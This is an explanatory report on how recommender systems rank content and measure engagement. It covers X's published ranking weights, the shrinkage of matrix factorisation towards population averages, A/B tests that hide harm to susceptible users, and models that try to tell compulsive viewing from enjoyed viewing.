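# How recommender systems treat individual differences and vulnerability to compulsive engagement

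## What is a recommender system, and what is compulsive use?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as videos, posts, songs or products, for each user of a service. Facebook once showed people posts from friends and followed pages in date order, but it and its rivals now rank items by predicting how each person will respond. TikTok, the short-video app, is built around such predictions. *TikTok and Eating Disorders* (Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain, 2026) describes how the app opens straight onto an endless stream of recommended clips, which new users see before they follow anyone. Compulsive use is use that a person finds hard to stop even though it conflicts with their own goals. What a feed shows a person, how much they use it, and whether either does harm are separate questions, though public argument tends to treat them as one. Someone may watch for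 hours and enjoy it, or watch briefly and see material that makes an illness worse.

### One video's route through a feed

When a user opens Reels, the short-video section of Facebook, there are far more clips than any system could assess carefully in the moment, so the software first narrows the pool. According to *Facebook Reels AI system*, Meta's public description of the feed, the system gathers clips from accounts the user follows, clips like those the user has recently interacted with, and clips from similar accounts. A lightweight model then keeps roughly 10 to 100 of them. Engineers call this stage candidate selection. A clip removed at this stage never reaches the user, however well it might have scored later.

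"Similar" has a mathematical meaning in such systems. X (2026), formerly Twitter, describes the method in the documentation for its "For You" feed. One model converts a user's features and history into an embedding, a list of numbers representing the user, and another does the same for every post. The system then multiplies the user's list by the post's list, position by position, and adds up the results to get a score called the dot product. In an invented example with two-number lists, the user is (0.8, 0.1), the cooking clip is (0.9, 0.2) and a football clip is (0.1, 0.9). The cooking clip scores 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 and the football clip 0.08 + 0.09 = 0.17, so the cooking clip goes on to the next stage. The small model that X released for outsiders to run uses lists of 256 numbers. These numbers are set during training to whatever values help predict behaviour, so no position is labelled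 "cooking" or "football".

A larger model then estimates how the user would react to each remaining clip. The predictions Meta lists include how long the user will watch and whether they will finish the clip, like it, hide it, or move on to another reel afterwards. The inputs combine the user's recent behaviour with that of other people, such as how many watched the clip to the end. X's model estimates the probability of fifteen actions, from liking a post to reporting it.

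To turn these predictions into a ranking, the system needs an objective, the quantity that engineers build it to maximise. X gives the formula:

Score = Σ (weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ))

Each predicted action counts in proportion to its weight, and actions such as blocking, muting or reporting have negative weights. Suppose a like counts 1, a share 3 and a block −20 (again, invented figures). If the cooking clip has a 10% chance of a like, 2% of a share and 0.1% of a block, it scores 0.10 + 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.14. A provocative clip with chances of 15%, 1% and 0.6% scores 0.15 + 0.03 − 0.12 = 0.06, so it would rank lower despite getting more likes. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the weights, but X's description gives only their signs, not their sizes. In the formula, the weights vary by action but not by user, so predictions differ from person to person while the priorities appear to be the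 same for everyone.

X first released this code in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, questioned how much clarity a partial release could bring, since the role of the AI model Grok in the ranking remained unclear. The outline of a feed is therefore public, but most of the settings that would show a company's trade-offs are not.

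Once the clip appears on screen, the system starts recording engagement signals, which are behaviours it treats as evidence of interest. Some are deliberate, such as likes, comments, shares and follows. Griffiths and colleagues list many that are not, including watch time, replays, pauses and the speed of a swipe. An hour of thirty-second clips yields about 120 such signals even if the user never taps a button. The signals change the system's next predictions, which change what the user sees and responds to next, creating a feedback loop.

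Users can also say directly what they want, through a survey answer or a "not interested" button. These explicit preferences are much scarcer than engagement signals, and the two disagree. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking randomly chosen viewers to rate how well a video matched their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. Only 48.3% of the videos that Meta's earlier rules of thumb had marked as a match were a match according to viewers, and the rules missed more than half of the true matches. With a new model trained on the survey, the share of marked videos that were true matches rose to 63.2%, and the model's score is now one input to the ranking formula. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%.

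This is a real gain in accuracy, but the survey measures only how well a video matches a person's interests. A viewer who had meant to be asleep an hour ago could truthfully answer 5. Meta also counts it as a success when people come back more often.

### Measuring compulsive use

Researchers mostly use the term "problematic use" for compulsive use that disrupts sleep, work, study or relationships. Ciudad-Fernández, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use*, describe it as excessive, uncontrolled use that damages a person's personal, professional and social functioning. Hours alone do not identify it. Luo, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Determination the cut-off point for the Bergen social media addiction (BSMAS)*, surveyed 21,735 Chinese adolescents. Those above a clinical threshold for problematic use averaged 21.4 hours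 a week and the rest averaged 13.6, but the standard deviations were 21.4 and 15.6 hours, so the two groups overlap heavily. Griffiths and colleagues report that people with eating disorders found it much harder than healthy controls to disengage from TikTok, although usage records showed statistically identical amounts of use in the two groups.

Psychologists can't identify compulsive use from usage logs alone, so they rely on questionnaires. The most popular is the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, which Cecilie Andreassen and colleagues adapted from an earlier scale for Facebook. It has six items, one for each component in a general model of addiction by the psychologist Mark Griffiths (not the Griffiths of the TikTok review). The relapse item, for example, concerns how often in the past year a person has "tried to cut down on the use of social media without success". Respondents usually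 answer each item on a scale from 1 ("very rarely") to 5 ("very often"), so totals range from 6 to 30.

| Component | What the respondent rates | Reading by Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | Thinking a lot about social media or planning its use | Engagement |
| Tolerance | Feeling an urge to use it more and more | Engagement |
| Mood modification | Using it to forget personal problems | Problem |
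| Relapse | Failing to cut down | Problem |
| Withdrawal | Becoming restless or troubled when unable to use it | Problem |
| Conflict | Using it so much that work or study suffers | Problem |

The cut-off score for problematic use is less settled than the scale's popularity suggests. Bányai, Zsila and colleagues (2017) proposed a cut-off of 19 in *Problematic Social Media Use*. They gave the scale to a nationally representative sample of Hungarian adolescents, used latent profile analysis to sort 5,961 of them into groups with similar answers, and chose the score that best identified the highest-risk group. They had no clinical diagnoses, so the cut-off and the group it detects both come from the same six answers. They acknowledged that their cut-off could not replace a clinically validated one.

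Luo and colleagues compared the scale with clinical interviews. Psychiatrists who did not know the scores interviewed 252 adolescents at treatment centres for internet addiction and diagnosed 28 of them. A cut-off of 24 caught 27 of the 28 and wrongly flagged 2 of the other 224. A cut-off of 19 caught all 28 but wrongly flagged 36 others, so only 43.7% of those flagged had the diagnosis. The higher cut-off looks much better on these numbers, but they come from a small group of patients, nearly nine in ten of them male. The psychiatrists also applied criteria written for gaming disorder, so the diagnoses themselves assumed the addiction model. Other researchers use a cut-off of 18. *Examining the relationship between problematic social media use and caffeine use disorder* uses it but notes that no cut-off has been universally validated, and *Problematic social media use, digital health literacy,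 and psychological distress* stresses that a positive screen is not a diagnosis.

Even if everyone agreed on a number, surveys of the general public could still make a rare problem look common. Bányai and colleagues give the example of a test that detects 80.5% of true cases and correctly clears 82.4% of everyone else, in a population where 2.1% have the condition. Among 1,000 people, 21 have the condition, and the test flags about 17 of them. It also flags about 172 of the 979 people without the condition, so only 9% of the people it flags have it.

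### The dispute over the word "addiction"

Neither of the two main diagnostic manuals lists problematic social media use as a separate disorder. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 recognises gambling disorder and gaming disorder as disorders due to addictive behaviours. The American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5-TR recognises only gambling disorder, and includes internet gaming disorder for research purposes, according to *The Problematic Behaviour Scale (PBS-5)*.

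Researchers who favour the word "addiction" point out that people with problematic use, much like problem gamblers, report restlessness when they cannot get online, failed attempts to stop, and damage to work or relationships. ICD-11 has a category for other specified addictive disorders, and Potenza (2025), in *Online Behavioral Addictions*, suggests that problematic social media use may belong there. According to *Validation of the DSM-5 internet gaming disorder framework for clinical diagnosis*, many scholars want an independent diagnosis, citing links with poor mental health, impaired work and study, and suicidal behaviour. The paper acknowledges that much of this evidence is correlational, and other mental health conditions may account for part of it. *Research Insights on ‘Problematic Use of Short Video’* notes that many researchers prefer the term "short video addiction" because the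 symptoms resemble those of known addictions, although they differ in some respects.

Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues object that researchers arrived at the resemblance through a "confirmatory approach", taking the criteria for substance use disorders, rewording them for a new activity, and then treating the people who meet them as addicts. Constant thoughts are a bad sign when they are about a drug, but may mean very little when they are about a place where one's friends are. The critics cite a satirical study, with real participants, in which such a questionnaire classed 69% of people as addicted to spending time with friends offline.

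Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues gave two widely used scales, including the Bergen scale, to 2,761 adolescents in Spain. The answers fitted a model with two underlying factors better than a model with one. The first factor, which covers mood modification, relapse, withdrawal and conflict, was associated with more depression, anxiety and loneliness. The second, which covers salience and tolerance, was associated with less of all three and with higher self-esteem. Because the analysis entered both factors at once, the second result concerns adolescents with similar levels of the other symptoms. It also rests on two items per scale, measured at a single point in time. These findings count against adding all six answers into one score, but they do not show that preoccupation with social media is good for anyone.

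Luo and colleagues accept the addiction framework, but some of their results fit the critics' view. About a tenth of their large school sample scored high on salience and tolerance and much lower on items such as relapse. The Hungarian evidence fits that view less clearly, since tolerance was among the highest-scoring items in the group that Bányai and colleagues considered at risk.

Researchers disagree less in practice than their terms suggest. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues recommend questionnaires that focus on impaired control and functional impairment, and researchers who speak of addiction also look for both. The term "problematic use" covers both without settling the diagnosis.

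### What makes a user vulnerable

Writers on recommender systems use "vulnerable" in three senses, each suggesting a different remedy: a lasting trait, such as an anxiety disorder; a passing state, such as an anxious evening; or an effect of the product's design. *Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl, 2023) covers both traits and states by defining people as vulnerable if their psychological characteristics, permanent or momentary, make it particularly hard for them to choose autonomously and act with full awareness of the consequences. Setting also matters, since the risk-taking that can accompany bipolar disorder is dangerous in an online casino but may be harmless in a feed of recipes. The Bergen scale covers a whole year, so it cannot detect a single bad evening, whereas a feed collects responses every few seconds.

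In *Vulnerable by Design*, a 2024 workshop paper, Nyhan, Griffith and colleagues argue that a system can make its users vulnerable, and that researchers should look for the design features responsible. They build on the legal theorist Martha Fineman's view that vulnerability is part of being human rather than a trait of certain groups. They observe that laws and policies on AI and online platforms mostly define vulnerable users by characteristics such as age, disability or ethnic origin. Such definitions leave people out. For example, dieting videos may have no effect on most viewers but may harm someone with an eating disorder, a condition that the definitions they examine do not explicitly mention.

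The argument works as a criticism of defining vulnerability by a list of groups. A person can be at risk from a feed without belonging to any protected group, and defining vulnerability only by a person's characteristics draws attention away from the company's choices. However, the paper offers no new data, and its causal claims go further than its sources support. It describes health problems from excessive YouTube viewing among young people as a "direct result" of recommendations that constrain autonomy, together with young people's need for companionship. It cites a study of social comparison and body dissatisfaction in adolescent girls for this claim, which that study cannot support. Another example in the paper weakens an explanation based on design alone, because it includes the viewer's loneliness, depression and low self-control alongside recommendations as possible causes of excessive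 streaming.

Universal vulnerability also doesn't explain why most adolescents in the Hungarian and Chinese samples scored low on the Bergen scale, although they too used social media. To separate the explanations, an experimenter would have to change the design of a feed for some randomly chosen users and then measure compulsive use. If compulsive use fell about equally among people with and without known risk factors, the design would be largely to blame. If it fell mainly among lonely or impulsive people, the vulnerability would come from the combination of a person's traits and the product.

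## How can a personalised feed still treat people as averages?

Two people who open the same app see different clips, but averages over millions of users shape both feeds. The averages enter through the model that predicts each reaction, the objective that turns predictions into a ranking, and the tests that companies run before launching a change. Averaging in the model mostly affects people the system has little data on, while averaging in the objective and the tests affects everyone, however long their history.

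### The model

Matrix factorisation shows the averaging most plainly, because the population mean is a term in its formula. Netflix's recommender relied on the method about ten years ago, as Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) note in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, and researchers still use it as a benchmark. It predicts the rating that user u would give item i:

Predicted rating = μ + bᵤ + bᵢ + pᵤ · qᵢ

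Here μ is the mean of all ratings. The user bias bᵤ is how far this user tends to rate above or below that mean, and the item bias bᵢ is how far the item's ratings tend to fall above or below it. The last term is the dot product of the user's embedding pᵤ and the item's embedding, which captures this user's taste for this kind of item. For someone with no history, bᵤ and pᵤ are zero, so the prediction is the item's average rating.

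Most users have rated very little. In *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems*, Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues (2025) combined film ratings from the MovieLens site with content warnings from another site, Does the Dog Die? Their 162,541 users had rated an average of 141 films each, out of 32,604. With so few ratings, a model can easily mistake chance for taste, so engineers add a regularisation penalty. Training then minimises

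Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + λ × (sum of all squared biases and embedding values)

The larger λ is, the more evidence it takes to move a user away from zero, and therefore towards a prediction of their own. The effect is easiest to see for the user bias. Suppose a user has given n ratings, which on average differ by d from what the rest of the formula predicts. Setting the derivative to zero gives

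bᵤ = d × n / (n + λ)

With λ = 10, a user who rates everything one star lower than expected gets a bias of −0.17 after two ratings, −0.50 after ten and −0.91 after a hundred. Statisticians call this pull towards the population average "shrinkage".

The penalty acts on the user's embedding in the same way, one dimension at a time. Suppose one dimension stood for dieting videos, with a value of 1 for dieting clips and 0 for cooking clips. If someone had watched a thousand cooking clips and three dieting clips, only the three dieting clips would carry any information about that dimension. The model would keep 3/(3 + 10), or 23%, of the response it had measured. It can therefore treat a heavy user like a new one when a new kind of material appears.

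Shrinkage makes estimates of new users' biases more accurate on average. Suppose that a single rating contains random noise with a standard deviation of 1 star, while users' true biases vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.32. If the system estimated a user's bias from their first two ratings without shrinkage, the expected squared error would be 0.50. Shrinkage with λ = 10 cuts that to 0.085, averaged over all users. This pooling makes a feed usable in its first hour. But for an unusual user whose true bias is −1, shrinkage raises the expected squared error from 0.50 to 0.71.

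Engineers also choose λ by its average performance. Kovacs and colleagues tuned their model's regularisation and other settings to minimise the error on a held-out tenth of all ratings, so a group that supplies 2% of the ratings has little influence on the choice. A population trend can also describe individuals poorly. In their data, films with a warning for blood or gore had lower average ratings than films without it, but only 57.3% of a random sample of 1,000 users rated the films without the warning higher.

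Newer systems work directly from a user's history. Zielnicki and colleagues modelled the choices of two million Netflix users among about 7,000 titles. Their model uses one set of parameters for everyone to convert the sequence of titles a person has watched into a current state of preference, rather than keeping a separate list of numbers for each user. This lets the estimate follow changes in taste, and the model doesn't grow with the number of users. X describes a similar shift. It says its ranking model works from what a user has liked, replied to and shared, and that it has removed hand-designed features. But according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a commentary on the code that X published in August 2026, the system still combines recent history with a lasting embedding, a stored list of numbers, for each user.

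The models behind a personalised feed still average, but over people with similar recorded histories instead of over everyone, because predicting that group's mean reaction minimises prediction error. Suppose 100 viewers have identical histories, and 90 would swipe past a dieting clip while 10 would watch it to the end. The best available prediction for each viewer is a 10% chance of watching to the end. After the clip their histories differ, so later predictions can differ too. Differences that leave no trace in the log are still averaged, such as a diagnosis or the time someone meant to stop.

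Better personalisation measurably increases engagement. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that engagement on Netflix would fall by 12% if the company recommended whatever was most popular, and by 4% if it went back to matrix factorisation. The figures come from simulations with their model, which they checked against a randomised experiment. They decline to make precise claims about how much users benefit. All but one of the authors worked at Netflix and held a financial stake in it.

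Averaging in the model is probably less worrying for compulsive use than averaging elsewhere. An hour of short clips yields more than a hundred signals, so someone who scrolls every night soon has a record long enough to outweigh most of the pull towards the population average. The system may predict that person's next swipe very well, and its ranking then depends on how much weight it gives that swipe.

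### The objective

A ranking formula like X's applies weights to predictions of each individual user's reactions. Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that such a formula lets any reaction substitute for any other at a fixed rate. The weights set these rates, so if all users share the same weights, the rates are the same for everyone.

X gives the best opportunity to check this. It published its weights in 2023, when it was still called Twitter. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan described this as a first for a major social media platform. In August 2026 the company published the values that its May documentation had left out. Li and Gao report that the weight for a reply fell from 13.5 in 2023 to 5. The August code covers about sixty predictions,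 according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. A like counts 0.5, copying a link to the post counts 20, and a report counts −234. These weights multiply predicted probabilities, so rare actions need large weights to have any effect, and one actual report doesn't cancel 468 likes.

Each predicted second of viewing adds 0.004 to a post's score, so a predicted 60 seconds adds 0.24, nearly five times as much as a 10% chance of a like. The increase is the same whether the viewer had meant to be asleep or will be glad to have spent the minute on the post.

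The published code mostly supports the view that these weights are shared. skills.sh's *X Algorithm Scoring* reproduces a version of the scoring function that applies constant weights to a post's predictions and takes no separate information about the viewer. The August code makes an exception when two people follow each other, raising the weight on a predicted reply to an original post from 5 to 20, but this rule is the same for every viewer. Another option, off by default, would almost eliminate strangers' posts from the feeds of brand-new users.

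However, public code isn't enough to determine what X does in practice. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the version of X's older code that the company released in September 2025. It contains 30 ranking weights, all set to zero by default. The live system loads the real values as it runs, and these can differ between groups of users in an experiment. The code also passes the viewer's subscription status to the system that sets ranking parameters. X can therefore give different people different weights, but Bekavac and Mayer could not tell whether it does.

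Some platforms have begun to personalise how they combine predictions. *Pantheon* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the industry's standard practice as a formula with manually chosen weights, tuned with tools that do not personalise. Cao, Xu and colleagues work at Kuaishou, a Chinese app for short videos and live streams, which replaced its formula for live streams with a neural network that produces a single score from information about the user and the item. The company deployed it on a service with 400 million daily users, and the number of users who clicked on a stream rose by more than 1%. *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a learned replacement for the formula in Kuaishou's short-video feed increased time in the app by 1.39%.

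Pantheon is less personal than it first appears. Engineers train the network to make its one score match several outcomes at once, such as clicks and long views, and they give each outcome a weight in the training loss:

Loss = w₁ × loss(clicks) + w₂ × loss(long views) + ...

These weights are the same for all users. A little calculus shows what follows. For this kind of loss, the score that minimises it exactly is

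Score = (w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(long view) + ...) / (w₁ + w₂ + ...)

This is again a weighted sum with the same weights for every user. A network with more information can predict better and so rank better, but Kuaishou still defines a good outcome the same way for everyone.

Two proposals vary the weights themselves. *SaFRO* (2026), which concerns short-video search, generates new weights for each combination of user and query, within upper and lower limits that stop any one objective from dominating. *Rethinking Multi-objective Ranking Ensemble in Recommender System* (2026) uses a person's profile and context to decide how much each predicted reaction should count. So it is no longer safe to assume that every platform uses the same weights for everyone. But a system can learn personal weights and still aim for the same target for everyone. If that target is time in the app, the weights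 will adapt to whatever keeps each person there, rather than to what that person wants.

Personal weights might also change feeds less than expected. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranking system and ran it on posts about the 2024 US election. Substituting the 2026 weights, which cut the reply weight by almost two thirds, barely changed the order of posts (the rank correlation was 0.995). This may be because posts likely to attract one reaction are often likely to attract others. Larger changes to the weights can have more effect. Of the 2,083 sets of weights they tried, 1,489 kept the correlation with the published order at 0.95 or higher, but 137 pushed it below 0.90. Each set applied to everyone, and all the posts came from one election, so the simulation doesn't show how much a feed would change if long viewing had a negative weight for some people.

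### The product test

Before a company launches a new model or a new set of weights, it usually runs an A/B test. It assigns some users at random to the new version, leaves the rest on the old one, and compares the results. The main result is the average treatment effect, which Yun, Liu and colleagues (2026), a team at Meta, define in *Decoding ML Decision* as

Average treatment effect = mean outcome with the new version − mean outcome with the old version

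According to *Synthesizing Evidence* (2025), platforms typically decide whether to launch a change by testing whether its average effect differs from zero. The 5.2% rise in engagement that Meta reported for its survey-based Reels model is one such average.

An average can hide how gains are distributed among users. *Fairness through Experimentation* (Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a website with ten users who each visit once a day. A new feature doubles total visits. Everyone might now visit twice a day, or some people might visit more than four times and others less often than before. Most testing systems would report the same result in both cases.

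The same thing can happen with wellbeing. The figures below are invented for a case where the company can measure wellbeing, which may not be possible from behaviour alone.

| Group | Share of users | Change in wellbeing per person | Contribution to the mean | Change in daily use per person | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most users | 95% | +0.1 units | +0.095 | +1 minute | +0.95 |
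| Susceptible users | 5% | −1.0 units | −0.050 | +30 minutes | +1.50 |
| Everyone | 100% | | +0.045 | | +2.45 |

Mean wellbeing rises by 0.045 units and mean use by 2.45 minutes, so the company ships the change. The susceptible group makes up only 5% of users and is the only group whose wellbeing falls, yet it supplies 1.50 of the 2.45 minutes, or 61%. A company that tracked only minutes would therefore see this group as its greatest success. The group's wellbeing would have to fall by 1.9 units per person before the mean gain in wellbeing disappeared.

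Almost any change to a large service makes someone worse off, so a rule against all losses would stop almost all improvement. Judging changes by their average effect therefore works fairly well if the losses fall on different people each time. Suppose the company ships ten changes like this one. If a new random 5% of users lost out each time, about 9% would end up more than one unit worse off. If the same 5% lost out each time, each of them would end up 10 units worse off. The mean gain after all ten changes is 0.45 units in both cases. The second pattern is the greater concern because traits such as impulsivity or an eating disorder persist from one launch to the next.

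### What a test can reveal about a small group

Analysts can calculate the effect for a subgroup separately, but with less precision. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate is likely to stray by chance, shrinks with the square root of the number of people. For a group that makes up 5% of the sample it is larger by a factor of

√(1 / 0.05) = √20 ≈ 4.5

If results vary as much within the group as in the whole sample, the company would need twenty times as many people to measure the effect on the group as precisely as the overall effect.

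The lack of precision matters when the effect on the group is small, but it would not be a good reason for missing the harm in the example. The group's loss of 1.0 is about 22 times the mean gain of 0.045, while the standard error of the loss is only 4.5 times that of the gain. Any test large enough to establish the gain would also detect the loss, if analysts knew who belonged to the group.

Susceptible users are usually not identified. A screening test as accurate as the one in Bányai and colleagues' illustration would flag about 21% of users, and fewer than one in five of those would be susceptible. The average effect among flagged users would be −0.11, compared with −1.0 in the susceptible group, so poor identification can hide a large harm even in an enormous sample.

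The alternative is to search through many groups, which creates false alarms. If a change affects everyone equally and analysts check 20 unrelated groups at the usual 5% significance level, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent difference. *False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments* (2018) warns that analysts can always find groups that appear to differ widely from the average, whether or not the difference is real, and offers a method to limit these errors.

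Yun and colleagues define an individual effect as the difference between a user's outcome under the new version and that user's outcome under the old one. No test can measure this difference, because nobody uses both versions at the same time and the company sees only one outcome. The company can, however, estimate how effects differ between groups, known as heterogeneous effects.

### Whether companies look beyond the average

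*Concise Summarization of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Using Total Variation Regularized Regression* (2016), which includes work done at Microsoft, treats it as common knowledge that a treatment's effects on individuals can differ in size and even in direction. The 2018 paper on false discoveries describes changes that were meant to speed up an app but had mixed results on different phones. These are engineering concerns, and a phone model is much easier to record than a person's susceptibility to compulsive engagement.

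The professional network LinkedIn has published the most relevant work. Saint-Jacques and colleagues wanted to detect unequal effects without having to choose the groups in advance, so they borrowed the Atkinson index, which economists use to measure income inequality. For n users with activity levels x₁ to xₙ, it is

A = 1 − [(1/n) Σ xᵢ^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)) / mean(x)

The parameter ε, which here must not equal 1, reflects how much the decision-maker dislikes inequality. The index is zero when everyone is equally active. In the ten-user example, it stays at zero if everyone goes from one visit to two. If four users go to 4.25 visits and six drop to 0.5, the mean is still two, but with ε = 0.5 the index rises to 0.22. A decision-maker with this aversion to inequality would give up 22% of all visits to have the rest spread evenly.

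LinkedIn calculated the index for all of the thousands of experiments it ran over a year. Saint-Jacques and colleagues found that changes with no effect on the average often still affected some users, and that effects on inequality, good or bad, were often unintended. This is direct evidence that averages conceal differences between users in real products.

The index has two weaknesses as a safeguard against compulsive use. It measures how unevenly activity is spread, so it may not change if one set of users becomes less active and another takes its place. It also treats activity as a benefit, like income. If heavy users start using an app for another 30 minutes a day, the index will probably rise, but the rise will be interpreted as a gain for them and a sign that everyone else has fallen behind.

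*Representation-Aware Experimentation* (2022) reports that LinkedIn was running so many A/B tests, hundreds a day, that it was difficult to search every test, version and measure for unequal effects. The company therefore made wide use of quick statistics on group representation and supplemented them with a slower method that searches for groups affected differently by a change.

Companies also use subgroup effects to decide who gets which version of a product. LinkedIn once applied the same notification limit to all its members. In *Personalized Treatment Selection using Causal Heterogeneity* (2019), its researchers estimated how different groups responded to different limits and gave each group its own. Visits rose significantly, while the measures they wanted to protect, including how many people switched notifications off, stayed within acceptable bounds. *A Large Scale Heterogeneous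 Treatment Effect Estimation Framework* (2025) describes a system that Snap, which runs Snapchat, uses to estimate such effects and choose more relevant advertisements.

Judging by published work, Meta has gone furthest in tailoring ranking to different groups of users. Yun and colleagues describe software that divides users into segments by a recorded feature, such as the lowest and highest tenths of some measure of behaviour. It estimates how each segment responds to several ranking policies, then searches for the assignment of policies to segments that scores best on a weighted combination of measures. A language model helps staff choose among the candidates, and automatic checks reject any that rely on unstable features or statistically weak results. Meta has deployed the software on nine parts of its products. Each test used to evaluate it had 500 million users, so a 5% subgroup would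 contain 25 million people, which is large enough to analyse separately rather than relying on the average.

None of these publications reports a test of whether a change to a feed harmed people prone to compulsive use. Companies may run such tests without publishing them, and the same methods could be used to limit how much worse any group may fare. But segment-level analysis offers no protection by itself. If Meta's method were applied to the example above with minutes as the measure, it would identify the susceptible 5% as the segment whose use would increase most, and they would get the change even if the company withheld it from everyone else.

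## Can engagement data tell compulsion from enjoyment?

Suppose two people open the same app at eleven every night, watch the same thirty clips and swipe past the same ten. One enjoys it and goes to sleep, while the other had decided not to open the app that night and regrets it afterwards. Their logs are identical, so a system trained on behaviour makes the same predictions for both and shows them the same clips.

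Such a system relies on revealed preference, economists' assumption that people's choices show what they want. That is true of the first viewer but not the second. A more detailed log might contain clues, such as the time of day or the speed of each swipe, but somebody would have to establish which viewers wanted to stop before a model could learn what the clues mean.

### A user with two minds

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use a mathematical model of this problem to show that a company trying only to benefit its users can still make them worse off if it can observe only their behaviour.

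In their model, two decision-makers share control of each user. The impulsive one, "system 1", reacts to the clip that the user has just watched. If the clip appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective one, "system 2", decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the person's real ones. The model has four quantities:

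- v̄ is the average value of a clip to the user, for as long as system 2 is still interested.
- W is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time it takes to watch a clip.
- q, the "span", is the probability after each clip that system 2 still wants more.
- p, the "moreishness", is the probability that a clip triggers system 1.

A session then has two phases. The first lasts until system 2 has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) clips on average, each with a net benefit of v̄ − W. In the second phase the clips are worth nothing to the user, who stays only while system 1 keeps reacting. This phase lasts p/(1 − p) clips on average, and each one costs W. Adding the phases together gives

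Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected benefit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the user doesn't open the app.

Unwanted clips lengthen a session while reducing the user's benefit from it. Suppose a redesign adds x wanted clips and y unwanted clips to the average session and leaves v̄ unchanged. Engagement rises by x + y, while benefit changes by (v̄ − W)x − Wy. The user is worse off if y exceeds x(v̄ − W)/W. With v̄ = 4 and W = 1, this happens when the redesign adds more than three unwanted clips for every extra wanted one.

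The same values of v̄ and W give a simple case of two viewers whose session lengths look alike:

| | Viewer A | Viewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Span (q) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Moreishness (p) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Wanted clips per session | 5 | 2 |
| Unwanted clips per session | 1 | 4 |
| Average session length | 6 | 6 |
| Average benefit per session | 14 | 2 |

The two viewers' session lengths have the same distribution, not just the same average. Session length is the sum of two random waiting times, one governed by q and the other by p, so swapping the two values leaves the distribution unchanged. Even with a million recorded sessions from each viewer, a company could not tell from the lengths alone which viewer was A.

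Experiments on engagement can mislead the company further. Suppose it keeps increasing the moreishness of viewer A's feed and changes nothing else. At p = 0.9, the average session has grown from 6 clips to 14, but the benefit has fallen from 14 to 6. At p = 0.9375, the session reaches 20 clips and the benefit is zero. Any further increase makes the viewer quit, so the company sees a run of successful tests and then suddenly loses one of its heaviest users. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting that maximises engagement always leaves the user with no benefit.

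Moreish clips can benefit viewers in this model. If the value of every clip rose with moreishness, from 4 at p = 0 towards 5 at p = 1, viewer A's benefit would peak at a p of about 0.55. Engagement can also be a poor guide to benefit when impulse plays no part, as when people watch a long series of instructional videos although one short video would have been enough. Engagement is a good guide if none of the content the company could show is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value.

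The model is theoretical and uses no user data, so it shows how the two viewers could be confused but not how common viewer B is. It also assumes that people predict their own behaviour correctly and can decline to open the app. Someone who opens it by reflex could keep coming back after it had begun to do them more harm than good, so the sudden exit probably describes the most compulsive users poorly. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out habit formation, which formal models of addiction include.

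### Using returns to estimate benefit

Visits provide information that session lengths don't, because in this model system 2 controls the decision to open the app. Suppose W varies from day to day, as people have better or worse things to do. Viewer A's expected benefit is 20 − 6W and viewer B's is 8 − 6W. A opens the app on days when W is below 3.33, and B only when it is below 1.33. Their sessions still look the same, but A has more of them.

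Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, a paper from Meta's research laboratory, build a method on this idea. They drop the all-or-nothing decision to visit and use a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. For each user,

Rate of visits = base rate + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁d) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂d)]

The sum runs over past sessions, and d is the time since each one. The first term is the impulsive pull of a session, and the second is the effect of its benefit. Each α is the number of extra visits that a session directly triggers through that effect, and each β is the rate at which the effect fades. The central assumption is that β₁ is larger than β₂, so impulse fades faster than benefit.

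In an invented example, a session triggers 0.4 extra visits through impulse and another 0.4 through benefit. The effect of impulse halves about every eight hours (β₁ = 2 per day), and the effect of benefit halves about every week (β₂ = 0.1 per day). Immediately after the session, impulse adds 0.80 to the daily rate of visits and benefit adds 0.04. Three days later, impulse adds 0.002 and benefit adds 0.030. The extra visits therefore mostly reflect impulse soon after a session and benefit later on.

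Agarwal and colleagues connect visits to content by giving each user two embeddings, one for moreishness and one for benefit. The dot product of each embedding with the average embedding of a session's items determines the corresponding α. The system can then rank items by the benefit embedding alone. It learns each user's embeddings from that user's own visits, without pooling data across users as matrix factorisation does. This avoids pulling an unusual user's estimates towards the average, but it presumably requires a long history of visits from each user.

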